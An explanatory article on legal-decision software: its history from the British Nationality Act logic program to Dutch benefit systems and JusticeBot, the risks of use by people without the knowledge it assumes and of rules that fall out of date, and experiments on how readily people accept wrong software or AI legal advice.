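# Legal-Decision Software: Use Beyond Its Intended Users and Failure to Follow Changes in the Law

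## What is legal-decision software, and who was it written for?

Legal-decision software applies legal rules to the facts of a case and proposes or issues a decision. A benefits agency may use it to work out whether a parent qualifies for a payment, a tax office to assess a return, and a charity to guide a tenant through an eviction case. The classic form is rule-based, meaning that people write the law out as explicit instructions for the computer to follow. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s, at first for lawyers, but most of the people who depend on them today are not lawyers.

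### The parts of a rule-based system

The core of the program is its rule set, the legal rules as written into the software. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned most of the statute that defines British citizenship into code. Shortened to three lines, their rule for the opening section runs:

```
x is a British citizen
if x was born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983
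and, at the birth, a parent of x was a citizen or settled in the UK
```

Here x stands for any person, the top line is the conclusion, and the other two lines are its conditions. "Settled" is a legal term, so another rule defines it with its own conditions, and this continues until the conditions are plain facts such as a date of birth.

A separate component, the inference engine, applies the rules but contains no nationality law itself. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it searches for a rule with that conclusion, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions from another rule or a stored fact. If it finds neither, it prompts the user for the answer. In the sample session that Sergot and colleagues published, the user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that his father is William. The user then answers questions about William, and the program concludes that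 Peter is a citizen. The user can type "why" to see which rule prompted a question, or "how" to see the chain of rules behind an answer.

One question in that session is whether William had the right of abode on 31 December 1982 under the Immigration Act 1971 as then in force. The user types "yes", but few people could confidently answer that about their own father. Sergot and colleagues saw the difficulty and suggested that a human expert or a second program might supply the answer. The intended user of a program is someone with the knowledge its designers assumed. Designers often build that assumption into the questions, so someone who reads only the rules could miss it.

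Vague terms raise the same problem. The Act requires "good character" for some purposes but does not define it. The Imperial College team let the program assume that such a condition was met and state the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computing, objects in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) that only courts and tribunals can settle what such a phrase means, so they may disagree with an answer based on the user's own reading.

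### Advising and deciding

An agency can use the same rule set to advise an official or to replace one. *Talking About Algorithms* (Geirbo and Røste, 2023) describes a range of arrangements in public agencies, from decision support, in which a person decides with advice from the software, to full automation, in which the output takes effect without a person deciding. Its case is a rule-based system that NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, built for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The software checks the deadline, the applicant's age and residence, the medical information and the type of employment, and then calculates the payment, which a caseworker is supposed to check.

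Automation reliance means acting on software output without checking it, whether through a person's habit or an organisation's design. Automation bias is narrower. It is an individual's tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, including when the advice is wrong. A caseworker who trusts the software over a doctor's letter in the file shows automation bias. An agency that posts computer-generated demands that no employee has read relies on automation, even if all its staff distrust the software.

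Some legal decisions are hard to treat this way because the law deliberately leaves them open. Discretion is a legal power to choose whether or how to act after weighing the circumstances. For example, the Nationality Act allows the minister to extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another that applies only if the minister has decided that it should, so their program could record the minister's decision but not make it.

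### How the law changes

A legislature changes the law by passing a statute. The new text replaces or amends the old text from a stated date, and anyone can compare the two versions.

Courts can change the law without changing the text of a statute. In common-law countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia, a higher court's ruling on what a statute means is a precedent that binds the courts below it in later cases. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American bankruptcy law, under which a debtor can normally escape a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Congress did not define the phrase, so the federal appeals courts did. Most of them require the debtor to prove that repayment would rule out even a minimal standard of living, that this will probably last for much of the repayment period, and that the debtor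 has tried in good faith to pay. Two use a looser test that considers any relevant circumstance. As a result, a debtor in New York has more to prove than a debtor in Boston under the same statute.

A court overrules an earlier ruling when it decides that the ruling no longer states the law. Usually this is a higher court or the court that made the ruling. If the US Supreme Court rejected the three-part test, the text of the Bankruptcy Code would not change, but any program that had encoded the test would contain an outdated rule.

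An outdated rule is a rule in the software that no longer matches the law that applies to the case being decided. Old law often still governs old events. The question about William depended on the Immigration Act as it stood in 1982, so a program that held only the current version would answer it incorrectly. Keeping software up to date can therefore mean keeping the old rule and adding the new one, each with its dates.

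### An encoding is one reading of the law

Encoding means turning a legal text or ruling into program rules, and it always fixes one interpretation. In the Nationality Act, the need to choose arises as early as the second subsection, which treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK, unless the contrary is shown, as born there to a qualifying parent. The Act's logic suggests that such a child becomes a citizen at birth, but the time of birth may be unknown, so Sergot and colleagues used the date of discovery and called it an approximation.

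The words "unless the contrary is shown" posed a worse problem, because the team's system treated whatever it could not prove as false. If the team had coded the rule in the obvious way, the program would have been unable to prove that either of the baby's unknown parents qualified. It would then have concluded that neither did and that the baby was not a citizen. Parliament had meant the opposite. The team noticed this and rewrote the condition.

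Less experienced people notice less when they turn law into software. Escher and colleagues gave fifteen small teams of students and recent graduates the bankruptcy provision and asked each to build an advice tool for the public. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans, and courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment. Only two of the fifteen tools advised correctly on all three. Some stopped asking questions once the user reported owing child support, so a person who also had a student loan would not have learned about the hardship exception. Adding a law student barely helped, since one of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine teams made up only of computer scientists. Three of those nine found the courts' three-part test online but left it out because they preferred to follow only the wording of the statute.

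The teams worked for less than five hours. Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to those of charities and weekend coding events, and warn against extending the results to large commercial products. The error rate should not be generalized far beyond such settings, but it is still striking that most teams failed on the part of the provision with a settled meaning, since much of the earlier scholarship had assumed that settled law was the easy part to code.

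An encoding also has no legal authority of its own, so where program and law differ, the law prevails. Some governments have considered enacting code as legislation. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises a report by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes that advises against this, favouring computer models of statutes as a tool subordinate to the written law. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), a paper on machine-readable statutes, explains the constitutional concern behind their advice, which is that judges work by interpreting words and code leaves them much less to interpret. A more recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would pair statutory provisions with programmable clauses but also keep the code subordinate, giving each coded clause only the authority that the enacting statute confers.

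Some New Zealand statutes already allow agencies to make decisions by "automated electronic systems", so a computer's decision can bind a person even though the rule behind it is only someone's interpretation of the law. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes want Parliament to specify how to judge whether such an interpretation is legally reliable.

### From lawyers to benefit offices and the public

The Nationality Act program, the most famous demonstration of law as code, was an experiment that nobody planned to put to use. Fariba Sadri, then a student at Imperial College London, coded about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. This produced roughly 500 rules, about 150 of which ran on the group's microcomputer. The group chose this Act partly because it was too new for any court to have interpreted it, so there were no precedents to follow.

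Sergot and colleagues expected the law to change, so they kept the rules close to the wording of the Act to let later programmers update them as Parliament amended it and case law grew. But they reported that once there were hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force a major restructuring, and that whether it did was "largely a matter of luck". Software engineers use regression tests to guard against the damage such changes can do. In legal-decision software, a regression test is a stored case with a known correct answer, rerun whenever the software or the law changes.

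Through the 1980s researchers built many "legal expert systems", programs meant to reproduce the reasoning of a specialist. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, recalls an early belief that people without legal training would use them to get advice. That belief faded quickly, partly because the prospect of liability deterred developers from selling such systems to the public. Lawyers and judges became the intended users. The Latent Damage System was for specialists and covered six pages of dense legislation, and a program called CASE was meant to help magistrates with sentencing.

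The experts did not want these systems, and Leith says the designers had never studied what their users needed. CASE never got past the demonstration stage, and Leith doubts that technical law was ever the hard part of a magistrate's job. Barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of legal rules, and worried a good deal about whether the client was lying. Leith's deeper objection is that a set of rules stays fixed while lawyers argue over what the law means and courts keep reinterpreting it. He imagines two litigants showing the judge conflicting printouts.

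Leith had opposed these systems since the early 1980s and writes as a partisan. His claim that none of them succeeded relies heavily on programs from medicine, chemistry and mineral exploration, and he acknowledges that Sergot rejected his criticisms. *Utilising AI in the legal assistance sector* (2019), by Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, who build such software, instead attributes the decline to the field's attention having largely shifted to the web by the mid-1990s. They concede, however, that the systems can fall out of date, because grants may pay to build one for a free legal advice service but rarely pay to maintain it as the law changes. They propose a modest remedy, a decision-support tool that combines the program's information with an adviser's knowledge.

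Government offices, unlike barristers, had a use for the technology because they apply the same rules to case after case. Dutch benefit offices adopted rule-based systems, and NAV later did the same in Norway. Geirbo and Røste found that at NAV the work of interpretation also moved to developers without legal training, who translated the statute in consultation with caseworkers and others who knew the law. Somebody had to decide how the program would handle the problems they ran into, such as provisions that cancelled each other out and applicants who had no job and so no measurable loss of work.

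Most recently, developers have returned to writing legal software for the public, and any fear of liability that once kept it from ordinary buyers no longer does. Escher and colleagues list free tools that guide laypeople through eviction and immigration procedures, and commercial ones for tax returns, wills and prenuptial agreements. Many people now also put legal questions to language models, which have no written rule set.

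### Three failures

This history leaves legal-decision software open to three kinds of failure. Someone may use it without the knowledge its designers assumed users would have. People or whole agencies may act on its output without checking it. And it may contain a rule that was correct when a programmer wrote it but is now outdated because a legislature or a court has changed the law.

Legal-decision software was designed for experts, who might notice that the law had changed and disregard the software's answer. The people who actually use it often cannot do this, and when nobody else checks the output, the old rule continues to determine the outcome of cases.

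## What goes wrong when people other than the intended users rely on it?

An expert using legal-decision software does a lot of legal work that does not appear on the screen. A user who does not know about this work will not do it, but the program will usually still produce an answer.

Much of the work of using the software is deciding whether facts fit legal categories. In Quebec, for example, a landlord can end a lease if the tenant is "frequently" late with the rent and the landlord suffers serious harm as a result. A program can display that question, but the user needs some knowledge of past cases to judge whether three late payments in a year are enough. The program then uses the answer as a fact, so if the answer is wrong, the program can apply every rule correctly and still reach the wrong result.

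The user also has to recognise a case that the rules do not fit. Designers write for the situations they expect, and the program can process an unusual case like any other if none of the questions covers what makes it unusual. The law also requires steps that the program does not carry out, such as checking a doubtful figure or weighing someone's circumstances before cutting their benefit.

Finally, someone has to notice when the law changes. In their chapter of *Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (van Noortwijk, Schmidt and Winkels, 1991), Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen studied how to maintain software for British Coal, where clerks handled employees' claims for work-related injuries. A typical year brought 10 to 20 court judgments in British Coal cases and another 5 involving other employers, up to 20 new statutory instruments (rules that ministers make under an Act), 10 technical instructions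 and 10 to 15 changes of company policy. British Coal expected about 30 more changes from sources such as new medical opinion. That makes up to 100 changes a year in one narrow field, and a claimant using the same program at home would probably hear of very few of them.

Wrong decisions can arise even when a program's rules and reasoning are correct. De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002), in *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, asked how far this can happen. They drew five possible causes from earlier literature, all involving the interaction between program and user, and used them to look for risks in how one Dutch municipality processed income support claims. Developers who test a program only by comparing its rules with the statute would miss all five causes.

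### Two studies of Dutch benefit decisions

The most detailed field evidence also comes from the Netherlands. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) reports two studies of software in daily use, whereas earlier researchers had run laboratory experiments. For each study, Groothuis listed what the law required of a decision, then checked the file behind each decision in a random sample. Some requirements came from the benefit statute and others from general administrative law, which requires an authority, for example, to state its reasons in the decision itself. She sorted the errors by whether they concerned the decision's content, wording or procedure, and by how much the software supported the task that went wrong.

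| Support from the software | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Housing assistance, 200 decisions** | | | | |
| Full | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **General assistance, 30 decisions** | | | | |
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The housing decisions came from IHS, a system that the Dutch planning ministry built in the late 1980s. It processed 75% of application forms without human involvement. For the rest, a civil servant entered data when the program required it. The program generated every letter, and nobody read the letters before they went into their envelopes. The ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications in the year from July 1997, and Groothuis examined 200 of them.

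Groothuis found 21 errors, none of them in the content of a decision. All 200 applicants got the right outcome even though the calculation was complicated and the volume enormous, which counts in favour of automation. She attributes this result to the Housing Assistance Act, whose closed rules left no room for judgment, so the program could apply the same steps every time.

Finding no errors in a sample of 200 is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would have meant some 15,000 wrong decisions that year. The consistency that Groothuis praises would also have meant applying any wrong rule consistently, as happened in Australia's jobseeker system after Parliament changed the law. Still, clerks with pocket calculators are unlikely to have done better on a million applications.

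The software caused 19 of the 21 errors. In 16 cases the letter did not give adequate reasons, because some standard paragraphs left out steps of the reasoning. In three more, the program failed to verify data that the law required the ministry to verify. The other two errors were typing mistakes by civil servants, and neither changed the amount.

The inadequate letters made up only 8% of the sample, but at that rate about 80,000 applicants a year received a decision they could not understand. No employee had read those letters, so the recipient was the only person who might have noticed a mistake. Tenants are not usually thought of as users of legal-decision software, but the ministry in effect relied on them to check the software's output and withheld some of the information they needed to do so.

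The other study took place in the social security department of one municipality. Its officials used MR-ABW, a commercial decision-support program for the General Assistance Act. About 20% of Dutch municipalities used the program daily. It took the official through a series of questions, showed an intermediate conclusion after each answer, and then produced a draft report and a draft decision that the official could edit or print unchanged. The department decided 1,145 first applications in 1999, and Groothuis examined 30 of them. She found 25 errors, eight of them in the content of a decision. The department's manager went through all 25 with her and agreed that they were errors.

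Only one error occurred in a task that the software fully supported. Parents of children under five could keep part of their earnings without losing benefit, and one parent who qualified did not get this allowance. The rule in the program was correct. Groothuis thinks the official probably answered one of the questions wrongly, which would have made the program rule out the allowance.

Sixteen errors occurred where the support was incomplete. In 11 of them, the draft decision gave only some of the reasons or left important steps out of a calculation, and the official sent it uncorrected. The other five concerned sanctions. Article 14(2) of the Act listed circumstances that an official had to consider before imposing a sanction on a claimant. MR-ABW supplied a draft text for imposing the sanction but did not help the official consider those circumstances. In all five cases, the official used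 the draft without considering them.

The official has answered every question and has a finished letter on the screen, and nothing in it indicates that a step is missing. Software that does half of a task may be more dangerous than leaving the whole task to the user, because if the program had offered no sanction text, the official would have had to write it and might have opened the Act to do so.

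The numbers do not quite establish that. Officials made another eight errors in tasks for which MR-ABW gave no support, including all five procedural errors, so they were not very reliable without its help. Groothuis also does not say how many tasks of each kind the 30 decisions involved. If most tasks had incomplete support, most errors would occur in those tasks even if officials were equally careless in every kind of task. She did not compare these decisions with any made without the software, so the officials might have skipped the circumstances anyway, out of haste or because they did not know the provision. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice are a better way to distinguish these explanations.

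The sample is also very small. With five faulty sanctions in 30 decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The decisions also came from a single department, where one badly trained colleague could account for many of the errors, so the figures can't be generalized to other municipalities. The mechanism seems more likely to apply elsewhere, since all five sanction errors were of the same kind and occurred where the program's support stopped.

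The two studies do not show that software makes better decisions than people. The housing law consisted entirely of arithmetic and fixed conditions, while the assistance law gave officials discretion that they were expected to use. A fully automatic version of MR-ABW would have left the same circumstances out of every sanction decision.

The officials in the municipal study were also the intended users. They worked in the department the software company had written the program for and had case law and regulations available in its database, but they still left gaps where the program did. Groothuis did not study anyone with less training. Such people would probably do worse, at least at the tasks without support, where the officials had only their own knowledge to rely on.

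Groothuis recommends training that warns users against relying too much on the software. She also wants agencies to study complaints and new case law, and to adjust the program or the user instructions accordingly. Training seems the weaker remedy here, because officials would have to remember every time what the program omits. A developer could instead add a screen that lists the Article 14(2) circumstances and requires an answer.

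### How the software reached new users

Programs tend to gain new users gradually, and often for good reasons. A well-documented example is JURICAS, an Erasmus University Rotterdam project that began in the 1980s as a way to build advice programs for lawyers. According to De Mulder, van Noortwijk and colleagues, in *Knowledge Systems and Law*, each program was for a particular sort of user, such as a judge or a public prosecutor. Topics included dismissal, inheritance, sentencing and remanding suspects in custody. Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, cite the project's own report that more than a hundred lawyers used JURICAS in their work.

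JURICAS programs were designed to rely on a lawyer's knowledge. Where statute and case law gave no clear answer, a program often listed the possible solutions and had the user choose one. Its makers argued that this was useful because the user might not have thought of the alternatives. That is true for a lawyer, but a person who cannot judge between the alternatives has to guess, and the program continues as if the question were settled.

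The team then released the software without any legal content so that lawyers could write their own programs with it. Policymakers and managers also took an interest, and by 1990 De Mulder and colleagues were describing JURICAS as an advice system for implementing rules in general.

Van Noortwijk and colleagues describe how people who took the JURICAS course wanted something different from the software. They set out to build programs for the routine decisions in their own offices and did not aim to cover every case. If 90% of cases were routine, they encoded those and had the program report any case it could not handle. They also did not think the program had to follow every legal rule exactly, since the office did not apply every rule strictly anyway.

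The rules in some legal-decision programs record what an office does, which may or may not be what the law requires. The program's author knows the difference, but a successor who inherits the program probably does not. When a court later rules on a provision, it may be hard to tell which parts of the program, if any, that provision governed.

One such author worked at a Dutch municipal social service. After taking the course, he and a colleague were released from their normal duties to build a program for benefit applications, and by August 1990 it was ready for testing alongside the normal procedure. Van Noortwijk and colleagues saw several advantages. No outside programmer could misunderstand the rules, and staff could update the program themselves when the legislation changed. Routine cases would take less time, leaving more for the difficult ones, which are easy to overlook among many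 similar files. Decisions would also become more equal, because everyone had to answer the same questions.

As long as the people who wrote the program were also the ones using it, the intended and actual users were the same. But the plan already included a separate decision-maker, who would receive a report printed by the program and "after checking it, only has to sign it". Van Noortwijk and colleagues insisted that users would still need a certain level of knowledge and that the decision remained theirs. They also warned that other social services might have different policies and so could not always use the program as it was. However, they were describing their own software before it had gone into regular use, and the benefits they listed were mostly expectations. The municipal decisions that Groothuis examined nine years later, made with a different program, show how little a decision-maker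 may check before signing.

How much an office relies on software depends on the office as well as the software. In the 1980s researchers developed Tessec, a program for decisions under the General Assistance Act. Several studies found that it could improve those decisions, but the municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped. The later MR systems, which include MR-ABW, did the same job and, as Svensson (2002) points out, were very similar to Tessec, yet municipalities used them widely.

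Svensson explains this by a change in attitudes to the role of legislation during the 1990s, rather than by the software itself. *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (Svensson, 2002) adds three more specific factors: the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials and closer scrutiny of the municipalities. This is an interpretation of one country's history and would be difficult to test. But a department whose files are inspected by outsiders would plausibly value a program that takes every official through the same steps. If so, departments adopted the software because they wanted to apply the law correctly, and their decisions then became vulnerable to anything the program left out.

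Dutch benefit offices still use such systems. An entry by the city of Leeuwarden in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes an income support program that serves residents of about 80 municipalities. The entry lists the automatic completion of many requests as an advantage and states that the consultant can always depart from the program's suggestions. The register's *Process Knowledge Support* entry, last changed in January 2026, describes another rule-based program, in use since 2004, and states that a human employee always makes the final decision. Both safeguards are real, but they describe only what staff may do, and the officials in Groothuis's sample were also free to change their drafts.

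### A change of purpose

In all these cases, the software was still used to decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit, but by people it wasn't designed for. In other cases, competent users apply it to a different question.

The best-known example is COMPAS, an American program that uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. It computes a statistical score and applies no legal rules, so it is not legal-decision software in the sense used here, but it raises the same problem. Corrections departments used the score to plan treatment and supervision. In Wisconsin, judges also received it in the report they get before sentencing, and the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis mentioned his high risk score when ruling out probation.

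Loomis appealed, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also required reports that contain a score to carry written warnings, including one that COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and was not developed for sentencing.

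Judges know more law than the corrections staff for whom the program was intended, so the trouble was the new purpose rather than a lack of legal training. A high score can help a department decide who needs a treatment programme, but it does not tell a judge what punishment someone deserves. Designers can add explanations and prompts for new users, or an agency can train its staff. But if the purpose changes, somebody has to establish whether the program is suitable for the new one at all, because a better explanation of the score does not make it an answer to the new question. The Wisconsin court let judges use the scores, with warnings, which leaves each judge to work out how much a score counts if it is not allowed to decide anything.

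### Programs offered to the public

Members of the public have the least in common with the expert user. In *Substantive Legal Software Quality*, Lauritsen and Steenhuis observe that consumers increasingly rely on interactive programs instead of expensive lawyers, although the programs' quality is uneven and hard to assess. They fear serious harm to users who do not realise the risk. Their warning comes from within the field, as Lauritsen works at a company that builds such systems and Steenhuis at a legal aid organisation in Boston.

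Official programs have this problem too. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, offers an online Interactive Tax Assistant that asks taxpayers about their situation and answers questions such as whether they can deduct an expense. *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, found that the assistant presents complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple. As a result, its answers sometimes depart from the law, in some cases in the taxpayer's favor and in others not. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer generally cannot hold the agency to it. People who can afford an adviser may find out where the answer is too simple, but for everyone else the answer in practice serves as the law.

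A strong argument for simplification is that most people would otherwise get no help at all. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) cites a 2009 Canadian survey in which many people with a legal problem did nothing about it, often because they believed nothing could be done. A program that is right most of the time could leave such people better off, provided they can tell roughly how far to trust it.

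Westermann and Benyekhlef at the Université de Montréal tried to meet that condition by designing JusticeBot for lay people from the start. The first version, launched in July 2021, covers disputes between landlords and tenants in Quebec. They assumed that users would not know what the legal terms mean, but they do not let the program decide whether a term applies either. When a landlord is asked whether the tenant is frequently late, JusticeBot displays short summaries of up to five earlier decisions in which the judge said yes and up to five in which the judge said no. In one case, seven late payments in twelve months were enough, while in another, two in three months were not. The landlord answers by comparing these cases with their own situation.

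If the landlord also answers that the late payments caused serious harm, JusticeBot explains that the landlord may have a right to end the lease. It then shows how judges decided cases with the same two findings. Some ended the lease, while others only ordered the tenant to pay on the first of each month from then on. A program that encoded only the article on late rent would have missed the second outcome, which may be the most useful thing for a landlord to know when deciding whether to go to the tribunal. The last page suggests next steps, such as negotiating, seeing a lawyer or filing a claim.

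Legal experts built the questions by reading past decisions and tracing the steps that the judges had followed. As a result, the questions include requirements that are not in the legislation. In disputes over bedbugs, for example, judges ask whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated. Three of the student teams described earlier had left out such a requirement.

People had used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times by May 2023, with almost 90% of users arriving from the housing tribunal's website, but these figures don't show whether they used it correctly. Westermann and Benyekhlef report a survey in which 63% of respondents said they had received the information they needed to understand their situation, and 89% said they would recommend the program. Only 35 people responded, all of them volunteers who had reached the end of the program. More importantly, the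 survey measured satisfaction, and someone who misjudged their own case and received confident information about the wrong legal situation might be just as satisfied. Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that a user's wrong judgment can lead to inaccurate information, and call this a deliberate trade-off, since predicting the outcome by computer is also difficult. A test that gave lay people cases with known outcomes and compared their answers with the judges' would show how often they make such errors.

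Over 60 days, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords selected "Other" when JusticeBot asked them what their problem was. Either the program did not cover their problem or they did not recognise it in the list. This is a high failure rate for a tool with 127 legal questions, but these users at least learned that they had no answer. Without the "Other" option, many of them would have chosen the nearest category.

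JusticeBot helps its users classify their facts and, to a lesser extent, recognise a poor fit. It does much less for someone who needs to know whether the law has changed. Its makers often summarise commonplace decisions rather than landmark ones, because commonplace ones show how judges normally apply a term. That is a sensible way to teach a landlord what "frequently" means. But if a higher court took a new view of late rent, a landlord reading the old summaries could not tell that they were out of date. One of the legal experts who maintain the program would have to find and replace them.

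## How readily do people accept wrong advice from software?

Researchers cannot tell from case files like those of the Dutch benefit offices whether officials trusted their software too much or made mistakes for some other reason. In an experiment, researchers control the advice, know which of it is wrong, and can compare people who received it with people who decided alone or got the same advice from a person.

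Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied how 71 people responded to an expert system whose advice was wrong. Thirty-six of them agreed with the wrong advice every time. The other 35 disagreed at least once but may have accepted the rest, so people accepted at least about half of the wrong advice overall, and probably more.

Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, did worse on recall questions and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra explains this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology which holds that people sometimes weigh the content of an argument and sometimes go by a cue such as who is making it. On this account, the 36 hardly studied the advice and trusted its source. The participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the experiment can't show that low effort caused the agreement.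 Some people may have had little interest in the task, which could explain both their low effort and their agreement. Still, someone who remembers little is unlikely to have checked the advice closely.

An earlier experiment suggests why a computer might work as such a cue. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga found that 84 people considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same argument. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice appeared as if-then rules and they believed an expert system had produced it. Programmers like that format because an expert can check each step, but it may make other readers think there is little to check. However, the experiment measured opinions about advisers, which turn out to be a poor guide to whether people follow the advice.

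### Trusting an adviser and following it

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, gave 196 people two legal dilemmas, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, chosen because people in a pretest were almost evenly divided on them. Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. In the parole case, an argument for release raised support by 5.1 points and an argument against lowered it by 8.9. The AI's arguments shifted ratings about as much as the human's.

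Participants nevertheless approved of the AI less, by about eight points in the parole case and ten in the other. Their approval did not predict how much they changed their views. The pattern held in a second study of 211 people, in which a human and an AI argued opposite sides to each participant. People trusted the AI's competence slightly less than the human's, and its ethics and sincerity much less, but its arguments were just as persuasive.

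An agency whose staff say in a survey that they are sceptical of its software therefore has little evidence that they will override it. But the experiment does not show how often people accept wrong advice, because Aydin and Malle chose cases in which either decision was defensible.

For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. A lawyer and the language model ChatGPT-4o each answered every question. Members of the public in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on an answer.

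Fifty people who did not know who had written the answers gave the model's answers an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. When another 50 people saw the author's name above each answer, the difference nearly disappeared (7.42 and 7.30) because the lawyers' ratings were higher. The model's rating was no lower when people knew that a model had written the answer, so a label that only identifies the source seems unlikely to make users more careful.

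Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct, so preferring the model's answers is not in itself a mistake. In one of their examples, a homeowner wants to put up a metal fence, but the council has refused planning permission and insists on plain timber. The model advised complying with the council and did not mention that the fence might not need permission. The lawyer replied that a fence usually needs no permission if it meets certain requirements, which concern its height rather than its material or colour, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed the model's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

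The ratings also measure only what people say they would do after reading one paragraph. Some would probably look further if real money were at stake. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart and scored 59%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Law students with a court's case files

The recent experiment closest to everyday legal work concerns debt collection in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but court staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. For example, the plaintiff has to show that it owns the debt and that it sued within four years of the last payment. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a program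 that helps staff make these checks. For each requirement, a language model searches the case file, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and cites the passages it relied on, which the user can open in the original document.

The team tested the assistant on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of twelve cases. The team randomly chose which students got the assistant. Those students judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took about a quarter less time. They noticed most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some of its wrong advice on requirements that unassisted students judged correctly. Overall, correct advice prevented more errors than wrong advice caused.

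This result is much better than Dijkstra's, and several differences could explain it. The students had legal training, had just practised the task, had to answer a question about every requirement, and could see the relevant passage next to each recommendation. The assistant was also right at least 87% of the time on every requirement, but this probably matters less than it seems, because people have fewer reasons to keep checking a program that is usually right over months of work than in a four-hour session.

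Even without the assistant, court attorneys in Los Angeles review cases quickly, spending an average of four minutes on a case that has more than a dozen requirements to verify and about 55 pages to read. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases in which a creditor had requested a default judgment and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests without using AI recommendations.

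However, the citations only help a user check the facts. The lawyers on the team fixed the list of legal requirements as of September 2025, and the assistant's questions, the students' training and the answer key all follow that list. If one of the requirements changed, a student could open every cited passage, correctly agree with the assistant's reading of it, and still apply an outdated rule. This could happen fairly soon, since several judges at the court are considering a stricter interpretation of the rules on hearsay. Worledge and colleagues call this problem technological lock-in and say they have not solved it.

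### Evidence against automation bias

Researchers disagree about automation bias partly because they measure it differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. But a participant who checks every recommendation and finds it correct has the same agreement rate as one who accepts them all without checking. Worledge and colleagues used a better measure of harm. They looked only at wrong recommendations and asked whether unassisted people had done better on the same question.

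The experiments are also easy to confuse because some test whether people follow a machine more readily than a person, while others test whether people accept a machine's mistakes. In two Dutch experiments, participants evaluated a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, and it agrees with Aydin and Malle's findings. It does not show that people resist wrong advice, since they could defer equally to algorithms and experts.

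Stereotypes did affect the participants, who were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority with a negative reputation, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers in the Netherlands were also selective, trusting AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgment.

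Selective acceptance, in which people accept advice only when it confirms their own judgment, is safer than blind acceptance for many mistakes. An official who knows the work will probably question a benefit of ten times the usual amount. But experienced staff who accept advice this way would let an outdated rule through, because they learned that rule and have applied it for years, so its results look right to them. A new employee who had just studied the current law might be more likely to object. Selective acceptance could also spread the harm unevenly, because officials would be least likely to question an outdated rule that is too harsh when it is applied to people they already expect to be undeserving.

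Judges often disregard algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that several recent studies found frequent overrides. It also reports that judges followed recommendations from the PSA, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, 70% of the time. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which the review cites, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

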